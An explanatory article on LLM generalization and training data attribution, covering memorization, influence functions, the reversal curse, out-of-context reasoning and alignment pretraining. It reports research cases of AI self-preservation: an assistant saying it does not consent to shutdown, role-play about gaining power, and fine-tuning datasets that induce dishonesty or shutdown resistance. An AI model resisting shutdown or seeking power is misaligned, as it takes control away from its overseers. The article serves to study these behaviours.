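# How large language models generalize, and how their behavior is traced to training data

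## The question Anthropic asked in 2023

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behavior comes from training on an enormous amount of text, not from rules its developers wrote, and some of that behavior is unintended. Two connected lines of research try to explain how training produces this behavior. One studies generalization, which is how a model behaves on inputs unlike those in its training. The other, training data attribution, looks for the training examples responsible for something a model has done.

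On 8 March 2023, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published *Core views on AI safety*, which explained why it expected rapid progress in AI and listed six directions for its safety research. The fourth was "Understanding generalization". Anthropic wrote that language models had shown surprising behaviors, including creativity, self-preservation and deception, and that all of these must come from the training data, though the path from data to behavior is complicated. It asked whether a model that plays the part of a deceptive AI is engaged in "harmless regurgitation" of some nearly identical training text, or whether the behavior has become part of the model's idea of what an AI assistant is, so that it appears across contexts.

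### From training text to behavior

The complication lies in how developers build these models. A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It contains a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, often billions of them, and these determine the probability it gives to each possible next token. Training compares the model's predictions with real text and computes a loss, a number that measures how bad the predictions were. For a single token the usual loss is

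loss = −log p(next token, given the tokens before it)

With logarithms to base 2, the loss is 1 bit if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and 10 bits if it gave it one chance in 1,024. The gradient of the loss gives how fast the loss would change if each parameter increased slightly. Training moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this with more text.

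Pretraining, the first and longest stage, does this on a huge body of raw text such as news articles, code and forum conversations. Predicting a dialogue well requires some grasp of how different kinds of people talk and what they want. In its passage, Anthropic credits pretraining with models' ability to simulate diverse agents. Fine-tuning comes afterwards, uses far less data, and turns the pretrained model into an assistant or gives it a new skill. Sometimes developers supply sample prompts with good replies, and the model learns to predict the replies. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, people or another program score them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely.

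A model has far more parameters than a few thousand fine-tuning examples can determine, so many different settings fit those examples equally well. Polite answers, for example, are compatible with a model that has learned to be considerate and with one that has learned to please whoever is asking. Which one fine-tuning produces depends on the representations the model learned in pretraining. Grosse, Bae and colleagues made the same point in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), five months after Anthropic's essay. They wrote that a fine-tuned language model's built-in bias toward some solutions over others comes from everything it absorbed in pretraining, and that a generic preference for simple or smooth solutions does not describe this bias.

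Anthropic also guessed that some fine-tuning probably had unintended consequences, and later work supports that guess. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset of business skills that made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. It then describes an automated search for similar datasets, which read like ordinary training material but change a model's behavior on unrelated subjects. The search found 6,575 datasets, each with about 150 prompts and replies, across eight target behaviors, including resistance to shutdown. In a test on 64 datasets, machine learning researchers who read the data identified the behavior it would induce 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 86% for a leading language model. Because the datasets came from a deliberate search, their number doesn't show how often ordinary fine-tuning goes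 wrong, but the test does suggest that having a person read the data is a weak safeguard.

### How much models memorize

"Regurgitation" implies memorization, meaning that the model reproduces particular training sequences rather than applying a pattern it learned from many. The two can produce identical output. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin et al., 2025) gives the example of a training text that states the value of 2^100. A model that later produces the correct 31 digits may have stored the line or done the multiplication.

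Their way of separating the two is to measure compression. A model that has memorized a text makes it possible to encode that text in fewer bits. Some of the saving, though, comes from general knowledge of the language, so Morris and colleagues compare the trained model with a reference model that stands in for the general pattern:

memorization of x = H(x, given the reference) − H(x, given the reference and the trained model)

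Here H is the length in bits of the shortest description of x, which the researchers estimate from the probabilities the models assign. To find out how much a model can hold, they trained small models on random sequences, which have no pattern to learn, so anything a model retains is memorization. The total amount memorized rose with the amount of data and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

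One version of Meta's Llama 3 has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits each, its parameters could hold roughly 29 billion bits, or about 0.002 bits per token of training text. This is an extrapolation, since the models in the random-sequence test had at most 20 million parameters, and the 3.6-bit figure depends on the setup. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter in a related test with random labels, while *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts earlier estimates between 2 and 4. At any of these values, the parameters could hold only a small fraction of the training text. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, memorization of individual samples fell and predictions on unseen text began to improve once the data exceeded the models' capacity.

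An average of this kind cannot show where a particular sentence came from, because models memorize unevenly and are most likely to memorize text that recurs in the data. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) checked every output of three models against the models' public training data. When the prompts were ordinary sentences, between 0.4% and 2.8% of outputs contained a run of at least 50 tokens from the training text. When the prompt was the opening of a training document, the share was 9% to 13.6%. With no prompt, the share varied widely, reaching 41.4% for one model, and the long matches there were mostly duplicated boilerplate such as licenses, code and templates. All three were base models, which have not been fine-tuned, so the rates for an assistant could be higher or lower.

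Even a word-for-word match counts as memorization only after comparison with how well the model predicts similar text it has not seen. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison. On Wikipedia passages, the open model OLMo 2 32B correctly produced the next 10 tokens of unseen text about 24% as often as it did for training text, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization was predictability. At 50 tokens, the problem nearly disappears. The paper also examines a method that searches for a short prompt that elicits a given quotation. The method worked for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but it also worked for a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model's training had ended.

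### An assistant that refuses shutdown

Grosse and colleagues recorded an exchange that shows why Anthropic's question matters. A user told an early version of the company's assistant that an experiment was over and the staff needed to shut the assistant down, then asked if it consented. The assistant replied, "I do not consent to being shut down," and added that it enjoyed living and learning.

The most mundane explanation is that the model is repeating a stored passage from its training text, in which a machine or a fictional character refuses shutdown in nearly the same words. If so, a search of the data should find the passage. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) made a matching prediction for attribution. If models splice together pieces of training text, the sequences that most influence an output should express nearly identical thoughts. The refusal should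 also fade when the request is reworded or translated into Turkish, because the prompt no longer resembles the text leading into the stored passage.

Imitation depends less directly on any particular text. The model has learned from many sources what a certain kind of character is like, and the conversation has cued that character. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) argues for this reading. Nearly everyone who says "I" in the training text is a human being with a finite life, and films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator* include machines that fight to survive. The influential examples should share the reply's theme but may share none of its wording. In new situations, the behavior should depend on which character the prompt cues, so a prompt that reads like a film scene should bring out the refusal and one that sets up an ordinary office tool should not. Repeated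 sampling may also help test this explanation. The same paper points out that a chatbot playing twenty questions, asked repeatedly to reveal its secret object, will sometimes name a different one because it never settled on any. If the model is improvising a wish to survive, that wish might also vary between samples.

If the model has a disposition, it will tend to avoid shutdown whatever role the conversation gives it. The source in the training data could then be very hard to recognize. Fine-tuning examples that never mention shutdown might have produced the disposition, as the datasets of Ye and colleagues show is possible. Or it might follow from persistence at tasks, since a system can't finish a task after it has been shut down. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) notes that researchers have interpreted the shutdown avoidance of current models as a by-product of solving tasks rather than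 as self-awareness. Grosse and colleagues reasoned that if planning produced the reply, training texts about complex plans ought to appear among the influential ones, but they conceded that the influence might be spread so thinly that no single text would stand out. Predictions about behavior are firmer. A disposition should survive rewording, translation and a change of role. It should also show in what the model does, for instance with access to files or email, when nobody has brought up its survival.

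Imitation and disposition can overlap. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that pretraining teaches a model many characters and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If that Assistant resists shutdown, the model is imitating a character and also has a lasting tendency. The important question is then how stable the character is when the context changes.

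The sentence on the screen fits every one of these accounts. Grosse and colleagues describe this as a general difficulty, because a model could produce any given output in many ways, from memorization to creative problem solving. They could not directly rule out that a model gives reassuring answers to conceal other aims, though they thought this very unlikely for the models of 2023. Asking the assistant to explain itself would not help much, because the explanation would be another output of equally uncertain origin.

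The difference affects what a developer can do about the refusal. If the model is repeating a passage from its training data, the developer can remove the passage, and the refusal should disappear. If the model is imitating a character, the developer needs to examine which characters the data contains and which of them fine-tuning brings forward. Imitation is more dangerous than the word "regurgitation" suggests. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* warns that an agent with access to email or a bank account can do real damage while only playing a role. If the refusal reflects a disposition, training the model to stop producing the offending sentence might leave the tendency intact, and it could then surface in a setting that nobody had thought to test.

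### Evidence beyond the output

Researchers have since relied on three kinds of evidence. The first is an estimate of influence, which approximates, without retraining, how a model's parameters, and therefore its reply, would change if the training set contained one more copy of a given text. In the largest model Grosse and colleagues studied, the texts ranked most influential for the refusal to be shut down were mostly science fiction about humanlike AIs. The method has the advantage of working on behavior that a model already shows, but its scores are approximations, and in that study they covered only pretraining.

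Another approach is to write the training data oneself and then test the model in situations the data does not cover. Researchers found emergent misalignment this way, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model broadly harmful. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) applies the approach to self-preservation. The training examples were single exchanges. In the test, another model questioned the trained one for up to eight turns in each of 36 new scenarios, and a judge scored each conversation from 1 to 10. The strongest self-preservation came from examples in which the assistant spoke of its own stake in continuing. A comparison set kept the practical arguments against replacement but removed the personal stake. Experiments like this show that a certain kind of data can cause a behavior and how far the behavior spreads, but not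 whether similar data caused it in someone else's model.

The most direct evidence comes from adding or removing training data and training again. Under a definition described in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026), a model has memorized a sequence only if models trained without that sequence do badly on it. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) made such a comparison for computer code and found that 0.3% to 1.0% of samples met the standard for near-verbatim copying. The model reproduced many other samples, but the comparison model could write those too.

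Anthropic judged in 2023 that repeatedly retraining a large model on altered data would be prohibitively expensive. Fine-tuning is cheaper to repeat, and developers do change it in response to what they find. After linking Claude Opus 4.7's dishonesty to its business-skills training, Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8. Successive versions of a model also differ in many other ways, so this repair was only loosely an experiment.

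## Influence functions: estimating which training examples produced an output

Influence functions avoid retraining by working from a single trained model. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and machine learning researchers applied it to neural networks in 2017. Grosse and colleagues then scaled it to language models with tens of billions of parameters.

### Deriving the score

Suppose training has found the parameters θ that minimize the average loss over N examples. Now give one example, z, a little extra weight ε, so that training minimizes

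average loss over all N examples + ε · L(z, θ)

where L(z, θ) is the loss on z. As ε grows from zero, the best parameters shift toward values that predict z better. Adding a second copy of z corresponds to ε = 1/N, and deleting z corresponds to ε = −1/N.

The size of the shift depends on how sharply the average loss curves. At a minimum the slope of the total is zero. The extra term adds a slope of ε∇L(z, θ), where ∇L is the gradient of the loss on z, and the parameters have to move until the slope of the average loss cancels it. If H is the matrix of curvatures, called the Hessian, a small move Δθ changes that slope by HΔθ. So

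HΔθ + ε∇L(z, θ) = 0, which gives Δθ = −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ)

The last step turns a movement of the parameters into a change in the query, the output whose origin is in question. Let f(θ) be the log-probability that the model gives to the reply after its prompt. A small move changes f by ∇f(θ)ᵀΔθ, which multiplies each parameter's shift by its effect on f and adds up the results. Dividing by ε gives the influence of z per unit of weight. In the form that Grosse and colleagues use, it is

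I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

A positive score means that giving z more weight in training would make the reply more likely. The formula has a minus sign because training moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss.

G + λI replaces H because real networks break the assumptions of the derivation. Developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and many parameter settings fit the data equally well, so H may have negative curvatures or no inverse. G, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, is calculated as if the model's predictions were a linear function of the parameters near their current values, and its curvatures are never negative. Adding λI, where λ is a small positive number called the damping term and I is the identity matrix, increases every curvature by λ, which guarantees that an inverse exists.

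Using G + λI also changes what the score estimates. The formula now approximates a local adjustment to the finished model, which learns z slightly better while its parameters and its predictions on other data change little. This differs from training from scratch without z, which might lead the model to develop different internal mechanisms.

A model with two parameters shows why the curvature matters. Let G + λI have 10 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The first parameter is stiff, because changing it raises the loss on the training data steeply, and the second is loose. Let the query gradient be (1, 1), so that increasing either parameter helps the reply equally. Example A has the loss gradient (−2, 0) and example B has (0, −0.5). Then

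I(A) = −(1 × 1/10 × −2) = 0.2

I(B) = −(1 × 1/0.5 × −0.5) = 1.0

Without the curvature term, the scores would be the dot products of the gradients, 2 for A and 0.5 for B, and A would rank first. The curvature term lowers A's score relative to B's because A affects a parameter that the rest of the data constrains tightly, while B affects one that it constrains only loosely. If the training set has 1,000 examples, one more copy of B raises the reply's log-probability by about 1.0/1,000, or 0.001.

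### Scaling the calculation up

For a model with 52 billion parameters, the matrix G would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, too many to store, let alone invert. Earlier researchers avoided this with an iterative procedure that often takes thousands of steps and must restart for every query. Grosse and colleagues instead use an approximation called eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC).

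EK-FAC ignores interactions between layers, so each layer has its own block of G. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its block still has 16 trillion entries. But at each token, the gradient for a weight is the product of a signal arriving at the layer's input and an error signal at its output. If the two signals are statistically independent, a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix for the inputs and a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix for the outputs describe the block with 17 million numbers.

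The eigenvectors of the two small matrices give a set of directions in parameter space, and the eigenvalues give the curvature along each direction. These curvatures are somewhat wrong because the signals are not independent. EK-FAC therefore keeps the directions but remeasures the curvature along each one using the actual gradients. Inverting the matrix then only requires adding λ to each curvature and dividing by the result, as in the two-parameter example.

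Computing the gradients of every training example in a corpus would take as much compute as pretraining did. In some searches, Grosse and colleagues considered only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query, a filter that favors texts with similar wording. In others, they scanned at least 10 million unfiltered sequences and used each gradient for dozens of queries at once.

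### Influence in small and large models

Grosse and colleagues studied four pretrained models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. In the smallest model, the 20 most influential sequences for the assistant's refusal to be shut down shared little with the reply except short strings of words. One passage described Anglican churches in the American colonies as used to "existing under their own authority", and another described a government with no right to "continue existing". In the largest model, the top sequence was a scene in which Hal, a spaceship's computer, is sorry that the human crew cannot stay. The next sequence had no AI in it but shared the theme of survival, describing a man close to dying of thirst in a desert and facing a snake.

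Other queries showed the same change with scale. For a word problem about a girl selling hair clips, one of the most influential sequences in the smallest model came from a lawsuit over the clips on an elevator cable, while one in the largest model worked through a counting puzzle about friendships. The researchers also translated the shutdown exchange into Korean and Turkish. The English sequences that most influenced the original had almost no influence on the translations in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size. Repeating a stored English passage would not produce that pattern.

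Influence was concentrated in a small share of the training sequences, but still spread over many of them. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Grosse and colleagues interpreted a score of 1 to mean that one extra copy of a sequence would multiply the reply's probability by about 2.7, so these scores are on a different scale from those in the worked example. No sequence scored above 1 for the eight queries they plotted in the largest model. Since a whole reply contains much more information than a score of 1 represents, they concluded that the model had learned that information from many examples together.

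Researchers tested whether influence functions might be missing cases of copying by running queries with famous passages, such as the Gettysburg Address. The top results always contained the exact text. They found no such match for ordinary assistant replies, even when they searched specifically among sequences with overlapping words.

The scores also showed that what the models had learned depended too heavily on word order. The researchers invented a country, Astrobia, whose first president was Zorald Pfaff, and measured how much different training sentences would help a model complete "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was". Rewordings helped as long as the name came last. When the name came first, only the name itself had any influence, and removing the rest of the fact made no difference. Similarly, scores for translation examples fell by at least a factor of ten in some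 cases when the Mandarin came before the English. A related failure in models' behavior is the reversal curse, in which training on "A is B" does not teach a model to answer from B to A.

Grosse and colleagues attributed the assistant's role-play as a misaligned AI to imitation. When the assistant described plans to gain power and resources, the texts that most influenced the largest model's output were almost all articles about the catastrophic risks of AI. According to one, a robot sent to fetch coffee would have reason to disable its off switch. Imitation here therefore includes learning from explanations of how a machine might behave, as well as from stories about one. This makes imitation harder to distinguish from a disposition, because a model could learn the reasoning in such an article along with the character it describes.

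The evidence has several gaps. The scores covered only pretraining, so they can help explain how a reply became possible but not why the fine-tuned assistant produced it. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) address how to trace a fine-tuned model's outputs to its pretraining data in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*. The assistant was also larger than any of the four models. Grosse and colleagues scored only the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of the parameters, and searched only part of the corpus. They also excluded sequences whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens because these often looked irrelevant, but they didn't know whether the sequences were errors or real effects.

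*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* compares EK-FAC with a direct calculation of the local adjustment that the formula approximates, on small networks and on the 810-million-parameter model. EK-FAC did about as well as the slower iterative method and better than plain dot products, which supports the arithmetic. Most importantly, however, the paper did not check the scores by retraining, so the results don't show how closely a local adjustment resembles training on different data.

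### Checking the scores against known causes

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, obtained discouraging results for using influence scores to filter out harmful fine-tuning examples. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on 20 harmful examples mixed with a varying number of harmless ones, then checked whether the training example with the highest score for a harmful reply was one of the 20. With 20 harmless examples, the influence methods succeeded 82.5% to 95% of the time. With 230 harmless examples, they succeeded 0.1% to 21% of the time, while a random choice would succeed 8% of the time. A simpler method, which compares the model's internal activations on the reply and on each training example, still succeeded at least 96% of the time.

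The test favors methods that look for similarity, because Li and colleagues generally counted an example as influential if it belonged to the same category as the query. This criterion can miss harmless-looking examples that cause harmful behavior. But they also fine-tuned new models on the examples each method selected, and the activation method's choices produced better models on two of three tasks. They did not test the EK-FAC influence method.

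Li and colleagues offer damping as one explanation. If λ is large compared with most of the curvatures, G + λI is nearly a multiple of the identity matrix and the scores nearly reduce to plain dot products, which picked the wrong example in the two-parameter case. They also doubt that fine-tuned models have converged well enough for the derivation to apply. Their most fundamental objection is that changes in parameters do not correspond to changes in behavior. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmful data and on harmless data moved its parameters by about the same distance, but only the harmful data made it comply with most harmful requests. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because distance leaves out direction, which the influence formula takes into account through ∇f.

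Results from pretraining have been more encouraging, at least for reasoning. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and Bae (2024) scored 2.5 billion tokens of pretraining text for their influence on the answers of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For three simple kinds of mathematical problem, a document that influenced one answer often had a similar influence on answers to other problems of the same kind. Many of the most influential documents demonstrated a method in formulas or code. For factual questions, the influential documents mostly differed from one question to the next. Reasoning in these models therefore looks more like applying a learned procedure than retrieving an answer.

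The scores are less reliable for facts. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, cite a further result from Ruis and colleagues, who found documents supporting the fact among the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases. A missing document is hard to interpret, since the model may have learned the fact from somewhere else. To address this, Sindlinger and colleagues removed from a corpus the sentences with a particular property, such as a grammatical construction or a pair of names that express a fact, and trained one model with those sentences and another without them. They kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, and checked how many of the ten most influential sentences came from the removed set.

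The share of the ten top-ranked sentences that had the property varied widely. It was up to 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars". For reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself", it was at most 30% in the model trained on the most text, while an ordinary keyword search scored 100%. For facts, it reached 35% on one corpus and 26% on Wikipedia. These rankings used the difference between a sentence's influence on the correct test item and its influence on a deliberately wrong version. That comparison was essential for reflexives, but someone tracing an ordinary reply usually has no such pair.

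Many of the other high-ranking sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". For facts, 66% of the top sentences from Wikipedia mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. A sentence can be influential because it makes a name more likely in general, even if it provides no evidence for the fact. The facts were also hard to erase. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy on facts covered by the corpus by only 3 to 4 percentage points, which left 52 usable facts for one corpus and 261 for the other.

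Sindlinger and colleagues write that Grosse and colleagues found that surface features, rather than meaning, drive influence. That summary fits the 810-million-parameter model much better than the 52-billion-parameter one, and Sindlinger and colleagues acknowledge that larger models show more abstract patterns. Their models were about the size of GPT-2, smaller than any that Grosse and colleagues studied, and they trained each configuration once. The curvature term helped in their tests. K-FAC, the version of EK-FAC without refitted eigenvalues, was the most consistent method overall, and plain gradient similarity was the weakest.

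### From documents to regions of a corpus

If scores for single documents are noisy, averages over many documents may be more reliable. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues took this approach in *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026). They studied OLMo 3 7B, a model from the research institute Ai2, which has published the model's training data. They sorted the pretraining corpus into 576 categories by topic and format, sampled 5.68 million documents, and averaged influence within each category. They used TrackStar, which estimates curvature from compressed gradients, instead of EK-FAC.

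They compared four multiple-choice tests, covering reasoning and knowledge in social and scientific subjects. SocialIQA, the social reasoning test, had a different pattern of influence across the categories from the others. Its pattern correlated at no more than 0.22 with that of any other test, while the other three correlated with one another at 0.76 to 0.86. Social reasoning drew on literature, customer support conversations and question-and-answer threads. Knowledge of social science drew on much the same text as knowledge of natural science. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) adds that dialogue-rich writing mattered more for both reasoning tests than for the two knowledge tests.

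Matlin and colleagues then checked the map by unlearning, which means training the finished model further so that it loses what it learned from chosen documents. Forgetting the high-influence documents lowered the SocialIQA score by 1.6 percentage points more than forgetting random documents on the same topics. For the knowledge tests, the extra drop was about 0.2 points, too small to distinguish clearly from zero, and for scientific reasoning, forgetting the random documents did slightly more harm. These results therefore give the map causal support for one of the four abilities. Unlearning documents also differs from never training on them. In two other models with open training data, unlearning again had selective effects, but different regions of the corpus mattered, so a map made for one model may not apply to another.

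### Reinforcement learning

All these studies trace behavior to text that people chose for the model. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own replies, called rollouts. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested whether attribution can find the rollouts responsible for a behavior with a known cause. Nautiyal briefly fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model to introduce the habit of using the nonsense word "QZXBT", then gave extra reward early in training to some of the rollouts that contained it. The model learned to use the word when a prompt contained "frobnitz". In an earlier, closely matched setup, retraining without the rollouts given extra reward made the behavior 15 to 35 percentage points less frequent, while removing the same number of random rollouts had no effect.

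The attribution methods had a precision of about 40%, when chance was 9%, but ranking by gradient size alone, without reference to the behavior, did about as well. The training algorithm learns from differences in reward between replies to the same prompt, and the bonus created such differences, so steps with rewarded rollouts tended to have large gradients. The methods had found the steps in which the model learned something, but among those steps they did no better than chance at finding the rollouts that taught the behavior.

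Scoring each rollout separately gave inconsistent results. After correcting for each reply's fluency, Nautiyal measured how often a method ranked a reply with the behavior above one without it, where 50% is chance. Three training runs with identical settings gave 49%, 62% and 63%. When the model from the second run generated a fresh set of replies, the figure fell from 62% to 53%, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. A single training run could therefore have suggested either that the method beat chance or that it did not.

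One signal did appear in all three runs. The gradient of the trigger word pointed in a consistent direction, as long as Nautiyal defined the target using the word as it occurred in real replies. In the gradient of a whole reply, the many other tokens obscured this signal. Scoring individual tokens may therefore work better than scoring rollouts. But a nonsense word is an easy case, because flattery or a wish to avoid shutdown would be spread over a whole reply instead of one token.

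## Out-of-context reasoning: what models infer from documents they have read

Researchers use influence functions to trace a behavior back to the training text behind it. They can also write training documents themselves and test whether a model trained on them uses what they describe in situations the documents never show. This requires out-of-context reasoning, which means drawing a conclusion from facts that the model learned in training and that are not in the prompt. In-context reasoning uses facts that the prompt supplies.

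### Acting on a description

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, invented seven chatbots with different tasks and fine-tuned models on descriptions of them. One chatbot, Pangolin, was described as answering in German, but the documents about it contained no sample replies. The test prompt contained the chatbot's name and a question in English, such as one about the weather. The model passed if it answered in German without first writing out any reasoning.

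Training on 300 copies of one sentence about each chatbot did not teach the models to act as described. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, scored at most 6%, compared with 2% before the training, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise. With 300 paraphrases instead, the score rose to 17%. Exact repetition encourages memorization, so memorizing a description was evidently not enough for a model to act on it. Even the smallest models learned to recite the descriptions, but larger ones were better at following them.

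A harder version left out the chatbot's name, Pangolin, and mentioned only its maker, a fictional company called Latent AI, so the model had to combine a document about who made Pangolin with another about what Pangolin does. The best model scored 9%.

Descriptions also changed what a model learned from later rewards. In a reinforcement learning test, a film review earned up to 1 point for positive sentiment and 10 points for being in German. The prompt was in English and did not mention German. After 500 training steps, a model that had trained on the Pangolin documents wrote in German 88% of the time, while a model trained without them never found the bonus.

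### Facts that no document states

In the Pangolin experiment, some document always stated the fact the model needed. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could infer a fact that no document stated. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between familiar cities and a place called "City 50337". Each example gave one noisy distance to a city at least 2,000 kilometers away. The distances implied that City 50337 was Paris only when combined. Across five hidden cities, the models gave the right name 56% of the time.

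In another task, models trained on single input-output pairs of an unnamed function could often write its definition in Python. Models trained on individual coin flips had to tell a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time, which takes at least 122 flips to do with 90% confidence. In 22 of 24 training runs of GPT-3.5, the probabilities the model assigned favored the right coin.

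The models could not have been repeating a sentence from the training data, because none identified the city. A model might still have recalled individual distances when it saw the question and worked out the answer then. To test this, Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the training examples directly into the prompt of a GPT-3.5 that had not been fine-tuned on them. It could not identify the cities, so the fine-tuned models had probably worked them out during training.

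Attribution is difficult here because each hidden city had about 5,000 training examples, and deleting any one of them would presumably not have changed the model's conclusion.

The ability was unreliable in these models. They did poorly on more complicated functions, and when combining two functions they had learned separately, they beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks on which both were tested.

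### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model gave the right name 96.7% of the time when asked who fit the description, but was right only 0.1% of the time when given the name and asked what the person was known for. Paraphrases, larger models and the addition of other facts that appeared in both orders did not help. Yet a model can easily reverse such a sentence when it appears in the prompt.

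GPT-4 showed a similar gap with real people. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son when given her name. It identified a celebrity's parent 79% of the time and the celebrity from the parent 33% of the time. These results match the word-order effect that Grosse and colleagues found in influence scores.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that a sentence of the form "A is B" trains a model to predict B after A but does not directly train it to predict A after B. A model might also fail to reverse a statement because it has not learned that "son" is the inverse of "father".

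Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, separated these explanations by training small models from scratch on invented families. After reading only that A is the father of B, models trained under the right conditions could name A's son more than 95% of the time. That question requires the inverse relation but keeps A before B. The models did far worse when a question gave B and asked for A, so word order was the main problem. For facts about people's jobs, which the training text gave in both orders, accuracy was nearly the same in both directions.

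Training on both orders may teach the model two separate facts. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied training methods that hide part of a sentence and make the model fill it in. These methods helped models answer reversed questions, but accuracy fell to 0% if training never made the model predict the entity the reversed question asks for. In the models that succeeded, the internal representations of a fact and its reverse remained far apart, as if the model had stored two entries. The tests could have missed a more complicated link between them.

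However, a model can learn to answer some reversed questions without seeing each fact in reverse. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data. A model with 1 billion parameters then answered up to 50% of reversed questions correctly, compared with almost none before.

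A toy case with one married couple shows how such empty sentences could help. Let a, b and r be the vectors for Alice, Bob and "husband", and let the model be a matrix W that turns a question into an answer. Training teaches it that

W(a + r) = b, W(a) = a and W(b) = b

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives W(r) = b − a. If "wife" is the opposite of "husband", its vector is −r, and the question about Bob's wife gives

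W(b − r) = b − (b − a) = a

which is Alice. Without the identity sentences, W(b − r) could be anything. With many couples, one matrix cannot satisfy all these equations exactly, so the proof by Ma and colleagues relies on the tendency of training to find the simplest weights that fit the data. It also assumes that opposite relations have opposite vectors.

### Text about AI

If a model can take on a chatbot's behavior from a description, it might also take on the behavior that its training text attributes to AI in general. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. One model trained on ordinary web text, and another on text filtered to remove most material about AI, along with material about hostile nonhuman characters such as HAL 9000. Two more trained on the ordinary text plus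 about 1% synthetic documents about AIs facing high-stakes choices, with the AIs behaving badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

The researchers described a situation to the model, told it that it was an AI assistant, and offered it two actions, one of which was misaligned (contrary to what its developers intend). They had based the synthetic documents on the situations in one set of questions, drawn from articles, but not on those in a second set, drawn from textbooks. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before any fine-tuning.

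| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about good behavior had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the textbook questions. The documents about bad behavior had little effect. Random guessing would score 50%, so 45% and 51% both indicate little preference.

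Only the results from the model trained on filtered text bear on whether existing text was affecting the models' choices, and that model's lower scores suggest that it was. But the filter was broad, flagging 9.3% of the pretraining data, so the result does not show which kind of text mattered. The filtered model may also have been less familiar with the situations in the questions. Training was expensive, and the researchers did not repeat it with different random seeds.

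Some of the difference survived fine-tuning. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model given documents about good behavior. Surprisingly, the model given documents about bad behavior was also better aligned than the one trained on ordinary text.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tests the same documents on a more capable model, about the size of its reasoning model o4-mini. OpenAI added them in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. One copy of the model received 340 million tokens of documents about well-behaved AIs, another the same amount about badly behaved ones, and a third skipped the stage. OpenAI then trained all three to reason, using math, coding and question-answering tasks, with no safety training.

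On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the three models ranked as expected, but the differences were smaller. Both studies also found that documents about bad behavior can leave a model better aligned after further training. In OpenAI's conversation tests, models trained on either kind of document scored at least as well as the model that skipped the stage. OpenAI suggests that either kind may make alignment a more prominent subject for the model or make it better at recognizing tests.

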